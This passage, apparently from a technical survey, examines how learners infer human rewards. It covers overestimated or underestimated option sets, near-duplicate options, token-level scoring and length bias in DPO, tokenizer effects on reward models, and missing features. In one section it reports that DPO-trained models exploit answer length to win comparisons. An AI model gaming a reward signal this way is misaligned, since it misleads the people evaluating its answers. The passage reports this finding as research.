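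Proposition 1 states that a robot becomes too confident if it overestimates the user's options and stays too uncertain if it underestimates them. A longer list of options rules out more reward functions, because each one has more chances to prefer something other than the demonstration. Jonnavittula and Losey measure confidence by entropy, which depends on how evenly the robot spreads its belief across reward functions. Concluding that the robot becomes more confident when more reward functions are ruled out requires it to start with equal belief in all of them. If it starts out nearly sure of one and the demonstration rules that one out, it can end up less certain.

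According to Proposition 2, a robot that overestimates the user's options can, at worst, become certain of the wrong reward function. The robot's list may include an option that the user could not carry out but that the user's true reward function ranks above the demonstration. The demonstration then reduces the probability of the true reward function to zero, and no later demonstration can raise it.

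Proposition 3 concerns a robot that underestimates the user's options. In the worst case, the robot's list contains only the demonstration, which is then the best option under every reward function, so the robot learns nothing. It can't do worse, because the best of everything the user can do is also the best of any shorter list that includes it. The robot's belief in the true reward function therefore never falls below its starting point.

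Proposition 4 rules out an obvious remedy, which is to watch the user for long enough to see everything they can do. It drops the assumption of perfect rationality and uses the Boltzmann model. If a user has $n$ options with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance that they show a particular worst option at least once in $N$ demonstrations is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{n - 2 + e^{\beta}}{n - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

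The worst option is most likely to appear when one option scores 1 and all the others score 0. The user then picks it with probability $1/(e^{\beta} + n - 1)$. With two options, tilting the cup or flipping it over, and a $\beta$ of 5, that probability is 1 in 149. The chance of seeing the cup flipped over in 50 demonstrations is therefore at most 29%, and a 95% chance would require about 450 demonstrations. Users have no reason to demonstrate the worst option, because they are trying to show the robot what they want.

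Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates the alternatives itself by making the user's demonstration sloppier in three ways. It adds small random deviations, as if the user's hand had slipped. It looks for a similar movement that takes fewer joystick commands, as if the user had paid less attention. It also looks for one in which the user holds the joystick steadier instead of constantly adjusting it. Most of these versions spill more coffee than the user did, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

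Ten university students tested the method on three tasks that the researchers had made hard to demonstrate. In the coffee task, moving the robot arm across the table also tilted the cup. In the second task, random noise disturbed the arm while the students tried to stack a marker. In the third, they had to steer around an obstacle to a waste bin without being able to rotate the robot's hand. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the robot that compared them with sloppier versions estimated the intended reward more accurately than a robot that assumed the students could do anything. Its movements also came closer to what the students wanted. It also did better than a robot that used only random deviations. The students rated it higher than both, and the difference was statistically significant.

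The study shows that the method can work for people who can't demonstrate what they want. Because no participant could give a good demonstration, the study can't show whether the method is safer in general. A method that treats every demonstration as a failed attempt at something better might do worse with a skilled user who meant exactly what they did.

### Whether too few options is the safer mistake

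Freedman and colleagues suggest the opposite, erring toward a large list, because extra options slightly helped in class A2 and a list that includes everything the person could do can't fall into class B3. Part of the disagreement is about which extra options to expect. An extra option does harm when the person would have preferred it to anything they could actually do, as with the perfectly upright cup. It can help when it is worse than what they did, because it makes their choice look more deliberate.

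But whether an option is better or worse depends on the person's values, which the robot doesn't know yet, so a designer who lengthens the list can't tell in advance whether the result will be A2 or B2. Jonnavittula and Losey have good reason to expect the harmful result for users who control a joystick poorly, since they usually want to do better than they can.

Their claim that underestimating leads to caution also depends on the user being perfectly rational. Suppose a more skilled user can spill 50%, 55% or 100% of the coffee and spills 50%. Under the Boltzmann model with a $\beta$ of 5, a robot with the correct list becomes 89% confident that the user wants the cup upright. If the designer leaves out the 55% option, the robot becomes 92% confident, which is more than it should be. Even a user who wants the cup upright might easily spill 55% instead of 50%, so spilling 50% is weaker evidence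 when both options are on the list. Robots in Freedman and colleagues' experiments also tended to be overconfident when their lists were too short in the A1 sense.

Here the extra confidence is at least in the correct value. When people make mistakes, a short list of options can also mislead the robot. Suppose a user wants the cup upright and can spill 50%, 75% or 100%, but spills 75% by mistake. If the robot's list includes all three options, the user's choice is the middle one, and the robot's belief in "upright" stays at 50%. If the list omits the 100% spill, the user appears to have chosen the messier of two options, and that belief falls to 22%. Jonnavittula and Losey tested their method on simulated people who made mistakes, in four environments, and the results followed the pattern of Proposition 1. Robots that assumed too few options were cautious, and robots that assumed too many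 were overconfident. However, their proof doesn't cover people who make mistakes.

The proof of Proposition 2 also assumes perfect rationality, which makes overestimating look worse than it has to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a learner that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error in its model of the person, while one that uses the Boltzmann model is robust to a fairly wide range of errors. In the coffee example, the Boltzmann robot still assigns the truth a probability of 8% after one demonstration, rather than zero, so a good demonstration from another user could correct it.

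The most serious weakness is that generated alternatives may not be things the user could have done. Suppose a user wants to pour the coffee away but can't push the joystick far enough to spill more than 75% of it. Their true options are 0, 25, 50 and 75%, and they choose 75%. A robot given these options would assign only a 2% probability to the user wanting the cup upright. If it instead generates a sloppier movement that empties the cup, and compares the demonstration with that alone, the probability is 78%. The robot's list is short, but it isn't an underestimate as the propositions use the term, because it contains an option the user lacked. It belongs to class B3, in which the robot can learn the opposite of the truth.

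Learning nothing is also safe only if the robot responds sensibly to uncertainty, such as by asking the user or waiting. A robot evenly split between "upright" and "spill" has no more reason to hold the cup level than to turn it over, so if it has to act on its starting assumptions, the result may be as bad as if it held a false belief.

### Evidence from travelers and shoppers

Economists face the same choice between long and short lists, and they call the options a person actually considers the "consideration set". Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 available options. The simulated people chose among those 10 according to the Boltzmann model, giving one attribute half as much weight as another. A learner that assumed they had considered all 100 overestimated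 this ratio by 32%.

Guevara then gave the learner a much shorter list, containing only what each person had chosen on this occasion and five earlier ones. Four-fifths of the people had three or fewer options on their list, yet the estimated ratio was only 4.6% off, a difference that chance could explain. With 20 earlier choices, the error was below 1%. People rarely reveal all their options, as Proposition 4 says, but a learner can recover their trade-offs without seeing every option by combining many people's choices. The short lists did make people's preferences look weaker. On average, the learner estimated a weight of 0.5 as 0.185.

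These results require conditions to stay the same from one choice to the next. When the options' attributes changed between choices, the learner with five earlier choices underestimated the ratio by 13%. The error became negligible only with 40 earlier choices, when three-quarters of the lists were complete. Guevara notes that travel times fluctuate in this way, but he also cites a public transport study in which lists built from similar travelers' choices predicted routes better than existing methods.

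A short list can also mislead because of how the analyst built it. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* proposed building lists from people's observed purchases, but Guevara later pointed out an error in the method. *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* explains the error with a person who buys product 1 and then product 2. One of the survey's methods compared this sequence with every possible sequence of the two products, including buying product 1 twice. But a person who had bought product 1 twice would have had only product 1 on their list. Both products are on the list only because the person bought each of them, so the valid comparison is between buying 1 then 2 and buying 2 then 1.

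The mistake made little difference in their simulations. Still, the same objection applies to Jonnavittula and Losey's robot, because it builds its list of alternatives from the demonstration. If the user had given one of the sloppier demonstrations, the robot would have compared it with even sloppier ones, so almost any demonstration would look like an attempt to do well.

The list of assumed options can greatly change estimates from real data. Crawford and colleagues used records of chocolate purchases to estimate how much advertising raises the value people place on a product. When the list included every product, a typical increase in advertising was worth 52.5 pence, nearly the average price of 58 pence. When it included only what each person had bought in the previous year, the estimate was 25.9 pence.

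Recent systems still use machine-generated alternatives. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that learns to score a person's input above slightly altered versions of it. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal learn a reward from a few features that separate expert answers from a language model's own attempts. This improved the model's answers, but the model's attempts aren't a list of what the experts could have written. For instance, if the experts had a strict word limit and the model did not, the reward could favor short answers even though the experts never preferred them.

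### Working out what people noticed

Instead of choosing a list in advance, a learner can try to infer the options and the preferences together. Masatlioglu and colleagues show how this can work under one mild assumption about attention: if a person doesn't notice an option, removing it doesn't change which other options they notice. Writing $\Gamma(S)$ for the options a person notices when the options in $S$ are available, the assumption is

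$$x \notin \Gamma(S) \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) = \Gamma(S)$$

Suppose someone picks tea but switches to juice when coffee is taken off the menu. Removing coffee must have changed what they noticed, so they must have noticed coffee before. Since they noticed it and still picked tea, they prefer tea to coffee. The switch would look irrational to an observer who assumes people notice every option, but it reveals both what the person noticed and what they prefer.

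Masatlioglu and colleagues illustrate the method with a supermarket customer who likes product A best, then B, C and D, and who visits only the first aisle, which has space for two products. The shop always puts C and D there when they are in stock. B can't share an aisle with D because both come in large boxes, and the shop puts A there only if space remains after the other products. When all four are in stock, the customer sees C and D and buys C. When D sells out, B takes its place and she buys B. When C sells out too, A appears and she buys A.

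Her purchase changed from C to B when D disappeared, so she must prefer C to D. It changed from B to A when C disappeared, so she must prefer B to C. She therefore prefers B to D. Under Bernheim and Rangel's well-known rule for judging welfare, however, D would be better for her than B, because she never buys B while D is in stock and buys D when only those two are available.

The method reveals nothing about people whose choices are perfectly consistent. Such a person may have noticed every option and picked the best each time, or may have noticed only what they picked, and they never switch in a way that would distinguish the two. The assumption about attention also fails if removing an unnoticed product from a crowded shelf makes its neighbor easier to spot. A change in what the customer buys then no longer shows that she had noticed the missing product.

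Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, obtain more precise answers by assuming that a person notices each option with a fixed probability and picks the best of those they notice. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of noticing option $a$. The person picks $a$ when they notice it and overlook everything they like better:

$$p(a) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \text{ preferred to } a} \bigl(1 - \gamma(b)\bigr)$$

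Suppose the peanut shopper prefers the cheap packet but notices it on only 40% of visits, while she independently notices the flashy one on 90%. She buys the cheap packet on 40% of visits, the flashy one on the 54% when she notices it but not the cheap one (0.9 × 0.6), and neither on the other 6%. A Boltzmann learner that assumes she always sees both would conclude that she prefers the flashy packet. If the shop stops selling the flashy packet, she still buys the cheap one on 40% of visits, but if it stops selling the cheap one, she buys the flashy one on 90%. Removing a packet changes sales of the other only if she prefers the one removed, so the experiment shows which she prefers. It also shows how often she notices each packet, since she buys a packet sold alone whenever she notices it.

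Manzini and Mariotti prove that only one ranking and one set of attention probabilities fit a person's choice frequencies if the data cover enough different menus and show how often the person chooses nothing. An earlier version of the paper, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), shows that if attention to each option can vary freely with the menu, instead of having a fixed probability, the model fits any data. A shop can record choices from different menus by varying what is on its shelves, but a robot can't easily remove one possible arm movement at a time from a user's abilities. A learner also can't check every possible list of options, since 100 options have about $10^{30}$ subsets. It could instead show people short menus of its own, as in preference comparisons, and vary what is on them.

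Some questions can be answered without separating attention from preference. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) argues that an economist who knows how people's choice probabilities respond to changes can work out the distribution of gains and losses among them without identifying their preferences or what they considered. The argument covers people who overlook options, as long as what they consider stays stable. A machine that suggests new options could violate that condition, because a driver who notices the track when the car proposes it is no longer choosing from the options she was considering when the log was made.

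## How finely actions are divided, from routes to tokens

A learner can list exactly the options a person considered and still misjudge what they want, because the Boltzmann model's predictions depend on how many entries the list has. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally. The model predicts she does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. She doesn't care about the color, so she presumably still drives half the time. But the list now has three entries with equal rewards, so the model predicts she drives only a third of the time. If the buses came in nine colors, the prediction would fall to 10%.

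Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. It is an example of the duplicates problem, which Gérard Debreu raised in 1960 as an objection to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice rule, which the Boltzmann model descends from. As economists interpret the model, the hidden considerations affecting one option must be independent of those affecting the others. Two buses that differ only in color share nearly all of these considerations. For example, rain at the bus stop makes both less attractive.

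The error also affects inference. If the commuter drives on half the days and the learner's list contains both buses, the learner can fit the data only by rating driving log 2, or about 0.69, above either bus. With nine colors, this false preference is 2.2. The engineer could give all the buses one label, but then the learner couldn't detect a preference for the blue ones if they turned out to be the express service.

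### Discounting similar options

Duplicates are hard to avoid when people choose among movements, since almost any path has countless near copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model that reduces the weight of each option according to how many others resemble it. For a finite list, it amounts to

$$P(c) \propto \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} s(c, c')}$$

Here $s(c, c')$ is the similarity of two options, which runs from 1 for identical options to nearly 0 for very different ones. The sum includes the option itself, so an option with no similar alternatives keeps its full weight. If the two buses count as identical, the formula halves the weight of each, and the commuter drives 50% of the time and takes each color of bus 25% of the time. If their similarity is 0.5, the prediction for driving is 43%.

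To test whether people choose this way, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention test. Participants picked a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route to the left of the obstacle and an equally long one to the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw two more right-hand routes, with the same length and number of turns as the original. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%. LESS, which counted the three right-hand routes as one, predicted no change. The actual share was 41%.

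A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS one. However, the test treated the first group's 47.5% as exact, although that group had only 40 people and the second had 37. After allowing for chance in both groups, the difference from the Boltzmann prediction is only borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.08. The study is decent evidence that people don't treat near copies as fully separate options, but it is too small to show how much people discount the copies.

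The effect on inference can be large. Suppose a driver can go left by one route or right by any of ten nearly identical ones. As with the two routes to work, she values one side at 1 and the other at 0, and the learner starts with even odds on which is which. If each side had a single route, one trip would raise the probability that she prefers the side she chose to 73%. With ten routes on the right, a Boltzmann learner that sees her go right reaches only 55%, because its model predicts that she will usually go right whichever side she prefers. If it sees her go left, it reaches 86%. A LESS learner that treats the ten routes as identical reaches 73% in both cases.

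The Boltzmann figures are wrong only if the driver doesn't choose among all eleven routes separately. Simulations by Bobu and colleagues support this. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model in a grid world with two objects, and the learner had to infer whether the simulated person liked to stay near each object or away from it. The learner gave more probability to the true reward function when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was Boltzmann or LESS. So the case for LESS in reward inference still depends on the small study of how people choose.

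Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm by hand while it carried a coffee mug. The participants had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own bodies. Because an arm can follow infinitely many paths, the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of 10 to 1,000 paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size and checked how much the learner's conclusions varied between samples.

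In the laptop task, the learner's conclusions from a single demonstration were more consistent with LESS than with the Boltzmann model when the samples had 100 paths or fewer. With 300 or more, the difference was not significant. When the learner used all twelve people's demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent conclusions for the smallest samples. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the heavy weight a Boltzmann learner gives to demonstrations with few near copies. This weighting leads to similar conclusions each time, but they will be wrong if those few demonstrations are unusual. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment measured only consistency, which a learner could achieve perfectly by ignoring the demonstrations.

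LESS also needs features to determine which options are alike. In one simulation, Bobu and colleagues hid from the learner two features that affected which routes the simulated person saw as similar, and LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model. They advise caution about this result. If a hidden feature makes every option seem distinct to the person, the person will behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts, and a learner that discounts near copies will discount options the person sees as real alternatives.

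### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token at a time, so its smallest action is to emit a token, which is often only part of a word. A designer can also treat a phrase or a whole answer as one action, much like choosing to list one direction instead of ten routes. But a label such as "drive" omits how the person drove, whereas a sequence of tokens normally spells out the full text. Because different texts have different token sequences, some reward function over those sequences can represent any preference between them. Dividing text into tokens therefore rarely makes a preference impossible to express, but it does affect how easily a model learns that preference.

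The reward function has to take context into account. If each token had a fixed score, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would receive the same total. A reward function over tokens also can't represent preferences about things outside the text, such as how long the reader had to wait for it.

The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. The word "buses" might be a single token, or "bus" followed by "es". A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) picks one standard sequence from all those that decode to the same text, as *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) sets out formally. Some designers use the alternative sequences on purpose. *TOAST* (2026) describes a tokenizer for robot movements that samples different token sequences for the same movement while the robot's policy is in training.

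### How a preference score adds up over tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method that trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a common goal: find a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from the reference count. (Most papers call this weight $\beta$, which here already stands for the reliability of people's choices.) For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the best policy is

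$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann model in which each answer starts with its reference probability as a weight. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

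The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. An answer of $n$ tokens therefore has the score

$$\hat r(x,y) = \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

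where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Each term is a log-ratio, which is positive if the trained model finds the token more probable than the reference model does. DPO puts the scores of two answers into the Boltzmann formula to predict which one a person will prefer, and adjusts $\pi$ until the predictions fit the recorded preferences.

### Ten tokens against thirty

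A sum over tokens depends on how many tokens there are. *Limite 1B*, a November 2026 technical report on a language model, describes the common correction of dividing the sum by the number of tokens. The following table compares a 10-token answer with a 30-token answer, with and without this correction, for $\lambda = 1$.

| Average log-ratio per token (short, long) | Summed scores | Predicted preference for the long answer | Mean scores | Predicted preference for the long answer |
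|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 3 | 88% | 0.1, 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 3 | 73% | 0.2, 0.1 | 48% |
| −0.1, −0.1 | −1, −3 | 12% | −0.1, −0.1 | 50% |

In the second row, the short answer is better per token, but the long one has the higher sum. In the last row, the sum penalizes length instead. This case is realistic because *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that, on text typical of the reference model, the average log-ratio must become negative as training changes the policy. So the formula does not inherently favor long answers, and the direction of the bias depends on the data and the stage of training.

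In practice the bias tends to favor longer answers. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the preferred answer is usually the longer of the two, so its tokens carry more total weight in training. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that models trained with DPO exploited length heavily. A penalty on length raised their win rates by up to 20% when the comparison controlled for length. When Rafailov and colleagues searched for the answers with the highest probability under a DPO model, keeping five candidates at each step improved the results, but keeping more produced much longer answers that lost more often.

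Taking the mean also has drawbacks, since padding an answer shrinks the penalty for an error without making the error matter any less to the reader. Suppose one token in an answer gives a false dose of medicine, and its log-ratio is 2 lower than a correct token's would be. The error lowers the summed score by 2 whatever the answer's length, but it lowers the mean by 0.2 in a 10-token answer and by only 0.07 in a 30-token one.

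Averaging also makes every difference smaller, as the 48% in the table shows. *Limite 1B* compensates with a weight of 5, which would turn the 48% into 38%. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to its own variant of DPO significantly worsened results on two benchmarks, and notes that the change effectively reduces the weight. The worse results may therefore come from the lower weight rather than from averaging itself.

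A designer who corrects for length also has to know how much length people want. Park and Ermon observe that people often prefer a wordy, well-formatted answer even when it is less helpful, but a longer answer may also be better because it contains more. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several corrections on judgments by real annotators. One of them, R-DPO, removed between 77% and 89% of the extra length that DPO had added, but it went too far and left the model with a false preference for the shorter answer in pairs where length was at issue.

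### Larger units than a token

People usually judge whole answers, so a learner has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of tokens earned the judgment. DPO's original derivation treats the answer as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same formula holds if each token is an action and the situation $s$ is everything written so far:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

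A token's log-ratio is its reward plus a shaping term, which leaves the policy unchanged. DPO can provably represent any reward function over tokens in this form without changing the predicted preferences between complete answers. Moving from answers to tokens therefore loses no expressiveness, although many ways of dividing credit among tokens fit the same comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which a model trained on judgments of whole summaries scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. The accurate summary described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level position, and the other described a $250,000 offer for a management position. The model's scores for the false tokens stood out, while its scores for the rest of the text barely changed. It had learned to locate errors that no annotator had marked, though Rafailov and colleagues present this as an encouraging illustration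 rather than a measurement.

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, instead made the unit of action larger. Their example is "Big Apple", a nickname for New York whose meaning is lost if "Big" and "Apple" are separate decisions. The language model still generates one token at a time, but the training algorithm treats a run of tokens as one "macro action", whose probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Runs of one token give ordinary token-level training, while a run as long as the answer makes the whole answer one action.

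Training that treated runs of tokens as single actions reached the same reward as token-level training 1.7 to 2 times faster and went on to exceed it, with gains of up to 30% in summarization and programming. The model could write the same texts either way, so the improvement came from easier learning. Chai and colleagues also tried dividing the text by grammar, or where the next token became hard to predict, but runs of a fixed length worked best. That suggests that much of the benefit came from having fewer decisions to credit, and less from matching the units in which people think.

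Small units can also produce rewards that make little sense. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares a reward model that scores tokens with one that scores longer segments. In its examples, the token-level model gave high rewards to some letters of a word and not to others, and still rewarded a sentence when it was repeated. The segment-level model gave repeated sentences consistently low rewards. The tokens that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones may also carry little information about what people want. *ConfPO* (2025) trained a model only on the tokens it was already confident about. The model learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by those tokens, but its own answers came no closer to what people wanted.

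A training algorithm that reuses answers from an earlier version of the model also has to choose a unit. To correct for the difference between the two versions, it weights each unit by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If every token has become 10% more probable, the ratio is 1.1 for a single token, 2.6 for a 10-token answer and 17.4 for a 30-token answer. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes using the whole answer as the unit but taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.1 for both answers.

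According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the ratio for a single token is stable but gives a biased correction, while the ratio for the full answer is unbiased but varies widely. The geometric mean is steadier than the full ratio but still biased. The correction may not be what makes the method work. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed it but kept the rule that ignores answers whose probability has moved too far, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *HISPO* (2026) returns to units between the token and the answer, on the grounds that a single correction for a long chain of reasoning cannot distinguish its parts.

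### The tokenizer's effect on reward models

The number of tokens in an answer depends on both the tokenizer and the text. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a finding by Petrov and colleagues that the number of tokens needed for the same content varied 2-fold to 15-fold across languages. The 10-token and 30-token answers above could be the same sentence in two languages.

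Cutting a phrase into more tokens doesn't change its total log-ratio, as long as the models give the phrase the same probability. *CTPD* (2026) relies on this to transfer preferences between models with different tokenizers, by matching spans of text and adding up the token rewards in each. Averaging removes the distortion from length but introduces one from the tokenizer, because the mean depends on how many tokens the phrase is cut into. Suppose that in two languages the preferred answer has a summed log-ratio of 3 and the rejected answer has 0. If the answers take 10 tokens in one language and 30 in the other, the difference in means is 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

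Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, leave out length normalization for this reason. They also add a term based on the ratio of the two answers' log-probabilities, to even out the training signal across languages. After training on human-corrected translations, their model identified the preferred answer more often than a DPO model in every language tested except English, with an average improvement of 16%. But their method also drops the reference policy, and they did not vary the tokenizer, so the gain can't be credited to the treatment of token counts alone.

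A reward averaged over bytes, the units in which computers store text, would still depend on how the tokenizer divides the text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows a similar dependence in the evaluation of language models. It examined models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. Although all the models were equally useless, a per-token measure of prediction error favored the smallest vocabulary, and a per-byte measure favored a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English text.

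There is little direct evidence on whether the tokenizer changes what a reward model learns, and there appears to be no set of reward models that differ only in their tokenizers. Controlled comparisons do exist for ordinary language models. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models with the same design, starting point and mix of training data but different tokenizers. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), building the tokenizer from English text alone made models worse at predicting text across 31 languages, the largest effect among 25 controlled comparisons. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they may inherit such weaknesses.

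The nearest evidence comes from scoring the same content in many languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on professionally translated prompts and answers in 23 languages. The models generally picked the better of two answers in over 90% of cases, but the same content scored higher in languages with less text on the web. With one passing score for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. One model scored an answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question at −4.51 in English, which failed, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

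Training on comparisons doesn't reliably prevent this. If both answers in every comparison are in the same language, adding 5 points to the score of every Ukrainian answer changes none of the predicted preferences, because the 5 points cancel, just as the prompt's term does in DPO. The offset does no harm when the model only ranks answers to one prompt, but it matters when someone uses the scores to filter answers.

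Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores to text that is less predictable to them, a pattern that measuring per token would have hidden. Total unpredictability over a whole answer varied 2.6-fold across languages and rose with the scores, but unpredictability per token was almost the same in every language. This is because tokenizers also split less familiar languages into more tokens. Unpredictability did not explain the whole effect, since an answer's language still helped to predict its score after controlling for unpredictability. The study can't isolate the tokenizer's contribution, because the models were also trained on different amounts of text in each language.

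Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Llama-based model gave "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28, although most people would regard these as the same answer. More common words scored higher in eight of the ten models, and in five after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

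That Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, while a Gemma-based model from the same developer favored words such as "love" and "wonder". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that Llama-based models tended to favor words about agency and Gemma-based models words about communion. Llama and Gemma have different tokenizers, but they also learned from different text. To separate the effects of tokenizer and text, researchers could train a reward model from each *TokSuite* model, using the same human comparisons, and check whether the reward models score the same answers differently.

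## Features missing from the description of outcomes

A learner can have the right list of options, divided finely enough, and still have no feature for what the person cares about. When road surface was missing from the outcome vocabulary and the two routes matched in every other way, the learner attributed the driver's choices to chance. Real options rarely match this closely. If the paved road also passes more shops, a learner with a feature for shops but none for surface will infer that the driver likes shops. It may later send her down an unpaved road with many shops.

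### Losing confidence when nothing fits

A robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat $\beta$, the reliability of the person's choices, as something the robot has to infer along with the weights $\theta$ on its features. If $\Phi(\xi)$ stands for the feature totals of a trajectory $\xi$, the Boltzmann model becomes

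$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)}$$

As before, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward matters, so the researchers fix the length of the weight vector at 1. $\beta$ is then high if some combination of the robot's features explains the behavior well, and low otherwise.

Suppose a robot's only feature is whether a cup passes on the far side of a laptop (1) or the near side (0). If a person takes the far side on 9 trips out of 10, the best-fitting $\beta$ is log 9, or about 2.2. If another person thinks only about keeping the cup away from their own body, and takes the far side on 5 trips out of 10, the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0. Every reward function then predicts the same behavior, so the robot's beliefs about the laptop don't change.

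Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who moved a robot arm by hand to carry a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief stayed spread over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

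The robot can also judge a push by comparing it with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who tilts a cup upright may also move it slightly closer to the table, but a push straight down would have lowered it just as far with less effort. The extra effort suggests that the person wanted something the known features don't describe.

In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the relevant feature was missing, a robot that discounted pushes it couldn't explain ended up closer to the intended behavior than one that learned from every push. The two did about equally well when the feature was present. Participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that discounted pushes, but they didn't rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

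Those ratings make sense, because learning less from a puzzling push only protects what the robot already had right, and the robot still doesn't know that the cup should be upright. If it was about to carry hot coffee past someone's face, ignoring that person's push could be worse than misreading it. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, which seems better when its existing plan might be dangerous.

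### When another feature stands in for the missing one

The method fails when a feature on the list varies with the missing one. In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their movements also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these movements, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took a short path without avoiding the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in any explanation of their movements. Given all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was still low, but it favored the explanation that people cared about the laptop.

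Analyzing the same data more carefully can't fix this, as the one-feature robot shows. If the laptop stands next to the person, keeping the cup away from their body may also take it past the laptop's far side on 9 trips out of 10. The best-fitting $\beta$ is then 2.2, the same as for someone who cares about the laptop. If someone later moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the robot may carry the cup past the person to avoid the laptop.

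A longer list of features gives the robot more chances to make this mistake. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, because with an expressive enough vocabulary, some reward function may explain almost any single demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations can show that no reward function explains them all. In the coffee task, moving the laptop between demonstrations would probably have helped more than repeating them. Language can also help. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses an instruction to identify which of five listed features matter, because a reward model that only receives the instruction as an extra input can still fit coincidental patterns.

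Confidence can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot's table feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the ideal movement dropped to the table at once and stayed there. People asked to keep the cup low brought it down gradually, which looked like a poor demonstration even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot still found the right weights. But the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and assuming the person had options they didn't have could presumably lower confidence in the same way.

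### Optimizing an incomplete reward function

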